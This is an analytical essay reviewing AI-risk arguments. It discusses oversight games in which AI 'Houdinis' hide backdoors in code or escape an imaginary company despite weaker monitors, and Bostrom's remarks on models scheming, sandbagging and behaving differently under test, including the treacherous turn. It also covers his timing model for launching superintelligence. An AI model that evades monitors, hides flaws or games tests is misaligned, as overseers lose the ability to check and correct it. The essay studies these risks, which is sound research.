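Engels and colleagues gave each model several ratings, because general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game. They measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had many models play each game in both roles, and estimated how a model's rating as Guard or as Houdini rose with its general rating. They expected skill to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once it plays perfectly, as happens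 with noughts and crosses. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly fit this pattern.

The main experiments used four games, and the success rates are estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below that of the system it supervises:

| Game | What happens | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly against them | 13.5% |
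| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from an imaginary company | 9.4% |

Success generally falls as the gap widens. In Debate it falls towards 50 per cent, the rate a judge would get by tossing a coin, so the figure for Debate looks much better than it is.

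These estimates already assume the best number of steps. Rather than supervise a much stronger system directly, a trusted model can supervise a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, skill rises point for point with general ability, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage. A single step would succeed about 9 per cent of the time. Two steps would each succeed half the time, for a combined 25 per cent. Four steps would raise the combined chance to 33 per cent, and more than four would lower it. If the game gives overseers no advantage, adding steps never helps. With a gap of 400 points, one step would then succeed 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent.

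### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will one day make it possible to estimate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they call apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 only after estimating that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Their paper puts his estimate at less than 3 in 100,000, while dev.ua, citing the Guardian, puts it at slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about 90 times lower.

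Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they build superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that if several companies calculated the number together, they would create political pressure for common safety rules. Regulators could compare the figure with risk limits in other industries. The paper cites American limits of 1 in 100,000 flight hours for fatal accidents and 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core.

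The constant describes a single attempt at control, but developers will keep building new systems. If each attempt has a probability *p* of failing for good, and attempts come at intervals of *τ*, the time until people are as likely as not to have lost control is

*t*½ = *τ* × log(½) / log(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 1 per cent, this half-life is about 69 years with one attempt a year and less than six years with one attempt a month. Building new systems less often would therefore reduce the risk even if nobody got better at supervising them, which gives Tegmark another argument for slowing the race.

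Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant is about 90 per cent. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, which reproduces the Guardian's report, says he reached it by calculations like Compton's. The four games can't support that estimate, although the failure rates in three of them were close to it. Researchers had told the models to play roles, and in Wargames another language model judged whether the escape succeeded. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that pretending to escape is very different from escaping, that people would spot many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code, and that real attempts at supervision might not be independent of one another. In Debate and Wargames, models with greater general ability were not much better at playing Houdini, which makes it risky to extend the results to superintelligence.

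The games also don't measure how likely an AI is to work against its overseers. Houdini always tries to win, because that is its role, so the success rates apply only to an AI that is already doing so. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a real system would work against its overseers, and oversight then failed 90 per cent of the time, the total risk would be 9 per cent. Because the experiments start with the adversary in the agent-centric risk picture, they can't show whether language models will become one.

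Engels and colleagues reply that their work is a first step, and that experts' current estimates of the probability differ enormously. They report that Amodei has put it at 10 to 20 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. A calculation has an advantage over Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 because critics can change one assumption and see how the result changes. At present, though, a company could choose the game that gave it the most flattering result.

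In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark offered a confined superintelligence as one of the futures readers might choose. He has since become much more exacting about control, and now wants to know the probability that the confinement would fail, or to see a proof that it could not. He has not been consistent about whether such a proof is possible. In September 2023, he and Omohundro argued that people could use proofs to control an AI, however superintelligent it was. Seven weeks later, in his Senate statement, Tegmark called superintelligence uncontrollable by definition but also asked for AI systems that are "provably safe and controllable".

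## Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia and his interviews since ChatGPT

Tegmark wants proof that people can control a superintelligence before anyone builds one. In *Deep Utopia*, his first book since ChatGPT, Bostrom supposes that people have succeeded in controlling it and asks what would then make human life worth living. The change of subject made some people wonder whether he had changed his mind about the danger. In July 2024 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him for the NonZero Newsletter (2024), and one part of the conversation is titled "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?"

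Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* dates *Deep Utopia* to 27 March 2024. Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre Bostrom had directed since 2005, closed three weeks later, on 16 April.

### From unemployment to redundancy

Bostrom explained the book to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in a 2024 interview, available as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*. He began with the familiar worry that machines will take people's jobs. Nearly a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom thinks people work perhaps a quarter less than they did then and have taken most of the gain as extra consumption. Some of that consumption is of goods that people value for being better than their neighbours'. If one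 billionaire has a 200-metre yacht and another builds a 210-metre one, the first has to buy a longer one to keep the lead, and economic growth can't give them both the longest yacht.

People may therefore always want more money. But wanting it won't keep them in work if AI can do everything better and more cheaply. Bostrom expects nearly full unemployment if AI succeeds, with a few exceptions.

In the book he calls this shallow redundancy. People without jobs could still get fit, educate themselves or redecorate their homes. In deep redundancy, these efforts would be pointless too, because a machine could always achieve the same result more easily. A drug might replace exercise, and an AI that knew a homeowner's taste could choose better curtains than the owner would. Rich people who don't need jobs today don't show what this would be like, since they still have to exercise to stay fit.

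Bostrom compares the tasks that life imposes on people to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He asked Greenberg whether people without such tasks would turn into "contented pleasure blobs". He also imagines a "plastic" world, in which technology can reshape people's minds as easily as their surroundings. People there could switch off boredom, so in the book Bostrom asks whether their lives would be good, not only whether they would enjoy them.

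### What would still have value

Bostrom thinks getting rid of disease and other suffering might be reason enough to want such a world, but he sets this aside to look for positive values. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks could matter more than anything else on his list, though it is the least interesting to discuss. He suspects that people who look down on a life of pleasure would change their minds if they tried the pleasure future technology could offer. They might, but a person's enthusiasm after taking a powerful drug is weak evidence that the drug is good for them.

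He then adds what he calls experience texture, meaning that people could take their pleasure in something, such as beauty or an understanding of the truth. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into 18 holes using only a golf club. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that rule out help from machines. Bostrom told Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that people might "all be like children again." He said an AI could help them invent games, but they would have to play the games themselves.

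Getting the ball into the hole meets no real need, though, and some people want their efforts to matter more than that. Bostrom answers that one person can need something that only another person can supply. If Anna wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna to do a certain thing herself, then she has a real reason to do it and can't hand the job to a machine. Greenberg gave the example of a wedding speech written by an AI. However good the speech was, the couple might be disappointed that their friend had put no thought into it. Bostrom admitted that the version with two people was "a little bit hokey", but thought that traditions often work this way, since a community that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping up its tradition.

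This argument is persuasive if Ben would have had the wish anyway. But Bostrom also suggests that Ben could give Anna a purpose by arranging to be happier if she does something. A wish that Ben adopts to keep Anna busy seems as artificial as the rules of golf. The argument also depends on people continuing to want things from one another, and Bostrom is unsure that they will. He told Greenberg that AI companions might become better company than most people, and that a generation that grew up with them might see the preference for human friends as a hang-up. AI could therefore weaken the best remaining source of purpose as well as make work unnecessary.

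The last group is what he calls subtle values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there in the daytime but can't be seen until the sun has set. Today war, illness and the need to earn a living take up most of people's attention. If those problems went away, he thinks, it would make sense for people to care more about the subtle values. A sceptic could reply that they would only be talking themselves into caring because they had nothing better to do. Bostrom does not claim to have settled this. He told Greenberg that the book has no thesis to defend and that he was not trying to sell a particular vision.

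### A book that assumes success

*Deep Utopia* does not argue that AI will turn out well. Bostrom told Greenberg that the book "just brackets" three problems: alignment, the governance of AI, and the treatment of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may deserve moral consideration. He also said that most people's time should go into making sure humanity reaches a world where AI has turned out well without destroying itself first.

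In May 2026, Steven Levy objected in WIRED's *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’* that the United States already denies services to its poor and would not share the abundance that AI created. "You might be right," Bostrom answered, explaining that he had assumed in *Deep Utopia* that everything goes extremely well. He hopes the book will be useful to whoever eventually has to decide what kind of future to aim for, whether an AI company, a government or humanity as a whole.

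*Deep Utopia* therefore can't count as a retraction of *Superintelligence*, because it describes life after AI has gone well without estimating how likely that is. Bostrom assumes that people solved the problem of the treacherous turn before the story begins, so its absence from the book isn't evidence against it.

His interest in utopia isn't new either. He published "Letter from Utopia" in 2008, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called him arguably the leading philosopher of transhumanism, a movement whose members expect technology to transform human life and biology. When Levy asked what had made him more optimistic, Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist" and said that his excitement about AI was consistent with a real possibility of things going wrong, which was the subject of his 2014 book. A 2019 IAI interview has a similar label in its title, *A Frightened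 Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, though the editors may have chosen it.

### How he judges Superintelligence now

When Greenberg asked in 2024 whether language models had changed his view, Bostrom said that in broad terms *Superintelligence* had "held up really well". He said he hadn't changed his mind but could now see more of the detail. He was a little surprised by how human the systems are. Users sometimes got better answers from a model by giving it a pep talk, telling it to think step by step or that their job depended on the answer. Ten or twenty years earlier, he said, this would have sounded like a ridiculous case of treating a machine as a person.

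The likely explanation is imitation, since people tend to reply more carefully to urgent and serious requests. This matters for Bostrom's theory because in *The Superintelligent Will* he had warned readers against picturing an AI as anything like a person, and said that its motives could be stranger than an alien's. The surprise doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only that almost any goal is possible. But it is evidence about which goals are likely, and in these interviews he doesn't say how much a human-like character reduces the danger.

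He repeated the point in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), when asked which belief he had become less confident about. He named two updates: AI systems are human-like to a considerable extent, and the period in which they are roughly at human level and can hold a conversation has lasted at least several years. The second update is fairly small, because in *Superintelligence* he had thought that the step from human level to superintelligence might take anything from minutes to years, though probably not decades. Bostrom only notes the long period, which Ord attributes to the human text that models learn from.

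A long period with AI at human level gives researchers time to study the systems, but Bostrom also sees danger in it. He has compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation. He told Greenberg that if there is a black ball, it will probably come from AI of intermediate ability, such as a program that designs biological weapons before there is a superintelligence to defend against them. At the time of the Gulan interview, he thought AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from that stage.

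Bostrom has been careful about dates. In a November 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, published as Florence Read's *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023), he was asked how close AI was to escaping human control. He said this was not the likeliest outcome in the near term, but that no obvious barrier would necessarily prevent systems from reaching that level "next year or the year after". One reason he gave was that enlarging GPT-3 into GPT-4 had unlocked new abilities, and nobody knew what the next enlargement would do. The other was that networks sometimes memorise examples for a long time before suddenly learning the principle behind them all. No superintelligence appeared in those two years, which doesn't refute his claim that one was possible. But such a forecast can hardly be wrong, and it isn't very informative unless he attaches a probability.

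Bostrom's strongest evidence for his 2014 book is the growing situational awareness of AI models. He told Gulan Media that the most advanced models were becoming able to work out facts about their own circumstances, such as that they might have reason to behave differently in a test than in real use. He said that systems capable of scheming, or of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), were beginning to present some of the problems he had predicted from theory. This is the closest he comes in these interviews to restating the treacherous turn, and it is fair to say he still holds the idea. However, he was describing what models are able to do, and a treacherous turn also requires a system with a lasting goal to protect. A model can detect that it is being tested without having such a goal.

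Bostrom told Raskin that it would have been better if his worries had all proved false, because the world would then be safer. He called the difficulties with alignment "an unfortunate vindication".

### The tragedy of never building it

In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as something that ends the human story early or locks humanity permanently into a radically suboptimal state. He then told Read that it would be "tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", because all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. Together these statements imply that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, even if everybody kept living much as they do today.

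Bostrom calls a future "suboptimal" if it falls short of the best that humanity could have had, whereas most people would compare it with the present. He acknowledged to Greenberg that the concept of existential risk includes a value judgement, and that this matters especially for AI. He would find it a bit of a letdown if humans spent millions of years on this planet "doing the same old human things". Someone content with that future could accept all his factual claims and still not consider it a catastrophe.

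The factual premise is also open to question. Bostrom himself told Greenberg that humanity could in principle get most or nearly all of the same benefits without advanced AI, by writing separate software for every task, though he thought this much less realistic. If Tegmark is right about how much AI tools can do without superintelligence, a permanent ban would sacrifice far fewer benefits than Bostrom fears.

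The claim is much older than ChatGPT. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom included futures in which human life continues but never fulfils its potential, such as one in which a world government or a religious or ecological movement permanently stops technological progress. The next year he published "Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", about the vast number of happy lives that a spacefaring civilisation could support. He concluded that, if future people count equally, safety matters far more than speed, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

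His argument about the order of inventions is equally old. He told Read that if synthetic biology and nanotechnology come before superintelligence, humanity has to survive three dangers in succession, whereas a superintelligence that arrives first and goes well could deal with the other two. If each carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, humanity has a 73 per cent (0.9³) chance of surviving all three, compared with 90 per cent if AI comes first and removes the other dangers. But if people were so badly prepared for an early superintelligence that its risk rose above 27 per cent, they would do better to wait. Bostrom himself cautioned that people need time to prepare for AI.

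He had made the same argument about nanotechnology twenty years earlier. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called it crucial to give a superintelligence human-friendly motives, and also considered whether people should speed up or slow down its development. *Superintelligence* returns to the question of order in a late chapter. So he kept the claim about never building AI, and has stressed it more since 2023. By 2026 he had also become impatient with people who oppose building it. He told Levy that he was "irked" by the argument that AI developers are going to kill everybody, since everybody now alive will die anyway if nobody builds it. His 2026 paper on timing develops this second reason for building AI, which concerns living people rather than humanity's long-term potential.

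### Alarm that goes too far

Bostrom told Read in November 2023 that he had begun "in the last year or so" to fear that public concern about AI might overshoot and lead to a lasting ban. He said AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared say anything positive about it, and the result might be a "permafrost" in which nobody ever developed it. He thought this unlikely, but more likely than it had seemed a year before.

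This is the clearest case of developments since ChatGPT changing his opinion, because he gives both the date and the cause. He told Read that for most of his career society had regarded the dangers of AI as science fiction, so there was little risk of too much alarm. Then people saw how much the GPT models had improved, and within a year governments were discussing extinction. The language models affected this part of his thinking by changing public opinion. He didn't say they had made him think AI was safer.

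Bostrom told Read that the best level of concern about AI was slightly above the present one, and that AI was more dangerous than most people realised. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* reported that he still thought concern was too low, but presented his remarks under a headline about doomers going too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that most of what Bostrom said was common among people worried about existential risk. The exception was Bostrom's regret at having focused exclusively on the risks, which puzzled Mowshowitz.

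The harm from a ban on AI depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom's example was a decision to wait a thousand years, during which he thought civilisation was unlikely to stay on track. Ord's estimates allow a rough check. He puts existential risk this century at 1 in 6 overall and 1 in 10 from AI, which leaves about 7 per cent for everything else. If that rate stayed the same, humanity would have only a 46 per cent chance of getting through ten centuries, and would still have to face AI afterwards. A ten-year ban would add less than one percentage point of risk from other causes, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by even one point. Bostrom's worry is therefore a poor argument against a pause, though a good one against a ban that nobody could ever lift.

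Few campaigners ask for a permanent ban on all AI, and Ord and Tegmark both want restrictions that people could later lift. Bostrom could reply that a stigma might outlast the reasons for it, and that a public that has learned to fear superintelligence may never consent to it. The American and British bills of 2026 show that a ban has become a serious proposal in the three years since he spoke. But neither bill is likely to pass soon, and one country's law doesn't bind the rest, so a permanent worldwide ban still looks unlikely.

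In 2026 Bostrom still worried that AI might be slowed or halted. When Gulan Media asked him for the strongest moral reason to ignore the interests of AI systems, he thought all such reasons weak, but he listed the risk that considering those interests might provoke a backlash that slowed or halted AI. That May, in Atlantic Re:think's podcast *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), he explained why people should keep building AI even at the risk of annihilation. But according to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his July conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he also said a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make the outcome vastly safer, though he doubted that commercial and military rivals would agree to one.

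## Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper he posted in February 2026, Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people who already exist. He starts from the premise that all of them will die if nobody builds superintelligence, and about 170,000 die every day. He expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so every year of delay means more deaths. Several writers, including Russell, have compared the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, because a patient who refuses the operation is also in danger.

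In this paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, meaning that he counts only the interests of people now alive. He leaves possible future generations for another paper, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation.

### Why the tolerable risk comes out so high

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone at once, *L*₁ the average number of years people have left if it goes well, and *L*₀ the number they have left without it. Launching raises life expectancy if

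(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For *L*₁, he assumes that rejuvenated people would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives them about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The inequality then holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

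The limit is so high because the 1,400 years people could live are 35 times the 40 years they stand to lose, so a 1 in 35 chance of success is enough. Even with a 90 per cent risk that everybody would die immediately, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. The limit also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

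### How long to wait

Safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. His equations imply that people should launch once the risk has dropped to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

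With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, *p*\* is about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 10 per cent, which is Ord's estimate for AI this century, there is no reason to wait.

The best wait is short when safety progress is rapid, because the risk soon falls far enough. It is often short when progress is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. The best wait is long when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. With a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, it is about 31 years (misprinted as 14 in the paper's table).

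Bostrom then adds three refinements. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he values each year 3 per cent less than the one before. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, so he counts it as twice as good. Finally, people may value extra years less the more they already have, so he uses a figure from health economics that makes twice as many years worth only about 1.7 times as much. Each row of the table adds one refinement to the row above, and the waits assume that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The now-or-never limits after the first follow from his formulas.

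| Version of the model | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

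Discounting more than halves the 97 per cent figure, because it makes 1,400 future years worth only about 33 and the 40 years people already have worth 18. The waits change much less, which supports Bostrom's claim that the refinements don't overturn his basic result. But that result is very bold, because in the last row people who start with a risk of 80 per cent should launch after 12.5 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 21 per cent, while Russell wants that chance to be about 1 in 100 million a year.

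The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of those alive. Bostrom's figure of 1/40 implies 2.5 per cent, because he gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, whereas most real deaths come late in life. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, using actual death rates would lengthen the best wait in the first row of the table from eight months to roughly ten years. In the third row, where delay also postpones a better life, the wait would rise from nothing to a little over two years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version Bostrom posted on the online forum LessWrong, sensibly advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but assuming a constant chance of death consistently makes short delays look worse than they are.

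It also hides a conflict between old and young. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The first row's formula then implies that somebody with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and somebody with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many can't wait for the risk to fall.

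Bostrom considers the view that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. He rejects it because he expects superintelligence to relieve the illness and loneliness that old age now brings. Many old people want to go on living even under present conditions. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

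### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

These versions assume somebody could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom next separates the time developers need to reach AGI from a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help them, and then to slow as the easier problems run out. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. The first 1.3 years of a pause would cut the risk nearly in half.

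In one scenario, launching AGI today would carry a risk of 20 per cent, but developers need five years to reach it, and the risk falls by 10 per cent in each of those years. If that timeline is fixed, the best pause before launch is 3.6 months, and the risk at launch is about 8 per cent. If developers could have AGI immediately, the best plan would be to build it now and pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 10.5 per cent. The faster plan adds about 180 million expected deaths from AI, but it brings the launch forward by four years, in which about 250 million people would die at today's rate.

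Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

The short pauses depend heavily on his assumptions about safety research. Many of them last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would slow. He gives plausible reasons for this pattern but has no measurements of it. If researchers needed several years with the finished system before they made much progress, the best pause could be far longer.

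In another version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and must learn this from tests. A system with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe fails each test 30 per cent of the time. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and to wait after failures. In the five-year scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent and doubles the average pause to three years. But the timing model leaves out Bostrom's own concept of the treacherous turn, in which a system recognises the tests and behaves well until deployment. Such a system would pass every test and so bring the launch forward.

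A pause also requires a developer who is able to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He admits that present leads last only a few months, less than the 1.3 years in the example. A faster race could shrink them further, so following his advice to move quickly at first may make it harder to pause later. As a partial answer, he suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

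Bostrom is warier of longer bans like the one Tegmark campaigns for. He thinks a ban could push AI into military or secret programmes. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the ban, which could let AI leap ahead dangerously once it ended. The ban might also never end. It might be better in theory to allow deployment only after a system has met safety standards, as Russell proposes, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so his list doesn't show that a ban would be worse than the present race.

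### Future generations

Readers on LessWrong mostly objected to what Bostrom's paper leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared its moral view to that of a person who wants to live and doesn't care how many others die for it. He added that if previous generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct long ago.

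Bostrom had already told another critic that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct or say that he endorses it all things considered. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each have some influence in a "moral parliament", and thinks it worth finding out what each implies. In reply to Habryka, he argued that voters and governments do far more for present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, which the model assumes. Habryka is right, and even a little concern for the future changes the results.

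One reader calculated how much longer people would wait to launch superintelligence if they were willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. People would expect to live another 1,008 years on average, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves.

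Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model misrepresents even the people it includes, because it counts their years of life but leaves out their wishes for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours moving faster, so the two might roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the analysis of existential risk, which he had postponed and said he might never write.

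### Assumed lifespans and missing consent

The paper offers little argument that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. Bostrom told readers he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at quite high levels of AI risk. In the version on his site, he calls it "clear" that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calls this "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

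One reader complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but had never estimated how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He does show that this would matter. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to about six if death rates fell to the level he hopes for before anyone launched superintelligence. He told readers that progress in longevity medicine, perhaps aided by less general AI, would be a good reason to wait longer. So if Tegmark is right that controllable tools can cure most diseases, Bostrom's model implies a much longer wait.

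The average lifespan also depends on who gets the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by little more than four hours, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97 per cent to about 1 in 80,000. Bostrom conceded to Levy that the United States might not share the wealth AI created. The model has only two outcomes, long life and death. Other readers pointed out a possibility worse than death, that whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to keep everybody else in permanent servitude.

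Bostrom's comparison with surgery fits badly because a patient normally agrees to an operation and risks only one life. A few companies could launch superintelligence without asking anybody, including the young people for whom waiting is the better choice in his model. He replied that the paper examines which choices would serve which interests, regardless of who should make them. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. He also expects that the decision process won't be "maximally legitimate".

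In a footnote, Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. Another reader pointed out that, by the simplest model, it would then be worth killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when average life expectancy rises, and that it could be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable.

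The paper concludes that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting from the standpoint of people now alive. Levy introduced it to WIRED's readers as making a much weaker claim, that a "small chance" of annihilation might be worth the risk. Many of Bostrom's critics would probably agree with that weaker claim.

### Who would own superintelligence

In a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom had considered how to share the gains more widely. He proposed that private companies develop AGI and that investors worldwide be able to buy shares in them. The companies would have to follow stricter corporate governance rules, and a government would set out their rights and responsibilities, including on safety. He compared this with a national programme like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a consortium of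 countries like Intelsat, which ran early communications satellites. He thinks his model is less than ideal but more practical than these, especially if AGI is close, because the companies, stock markets and laws it needs already exist.

Open ownership could make the race less hostile, since a country whose pension funds own part of the leading company has less to fear from its success. But people need savings to buy shares, so many of the poor people who Bostrom says should want superintelligence soonest would own none of it. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host government not to seize their shares. And people without shares would still bear the risk of extinction, with no claim on the profits.

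The proposal also fits awkwardly with the later advice to be slow to berth. A company holding back a finished AGI for safety tests loses income every month, so its shareholders would have a financial reason to object. The government's rules would have to be strong enough to maintain the pause despite their objections.

### Whether the paper contradicts *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's theory has changed less than Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) suggests when it calls the timing paper a "striking evolution" from the caution of 2014. He had already said in a late chapter of *Superintelligence* that people who care mainly about those now alive have reason to want superintelligence sooner. In the 2026 paper he works out that case in detail. He doesn't retract his warnings about the danger, since the paper's tables cover risks from 1 to 99 per cent and he doesn't say which he believes.

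The paper's practical advice conflicts with Bostrom's 2003 paper. If future people count equally, as they do in the 2003 paper, launching four years earlier at two percentage points more risk is a terrible choice, unless waiting would make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as its possible practical upshot. Because the paper doesn't analyze the effects on future generations, it supports a more modest conclusion, that delay does real harm to people now alive and that anyone who proposes a long ban should take this into account.

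## Nick Bostrom on digital minds and the cosmic host

Bostrom's timing paper counts only people now alive, but he has long argued that machines may have interests too. In *Superintelligence* he warned of "mind crime", the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer. An AI that needed to understand human psychology might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were conscious. It could run trillions of them, experiment on them, and delete them once it had learned enough. This would happen inside the AI, so people who monitored only its effects on the outside world would miss it.

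Bostrom came back to the subject in *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018), four years before ChatGPT. He compared kicking over somebody's pyramid of pebbles with kicking somebody's dog. Kicking the pebbles may wrong their owner but can't wrong the pebbles. The dog has moral status, which means that its interests matter for its own sake, and he thinks some machines might have it too. He suggested that AI researchers adapt the rules for animal experiments, which are to replace the animals where possible, use fewer of them, and reduce their suffering.

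Bostrom answered people who would rather wait for certainty with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed up a building. One hears what might be knocking from inside. The other says it could be the wind, so they may as well release the gas. The story assumes a possibility that sceptics deny, because everyone agrees that a building can have a person in it, while some philosophers think no computer could ever feel anything. But Bostrom was arguing only for precautions that take little effort, which would be reasonable even if the chance that computers can feel were fairly small.

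### Minds that could claim nearly everything

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much happiness from whatever it consumes that maximising total happiness would mean sacrificing everybody else to it. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, who were colleagues at Oxford, argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that engineers might one day build such creatures. A super-beneficiary, in their terms, gets far more well-being than a person from the same resources. A super-patient has higher moral status than a person, so the same amount of suffering counts for more. Super-patients are the more controversial idea, because many philosophers think nothing can have a higher status than a human being.

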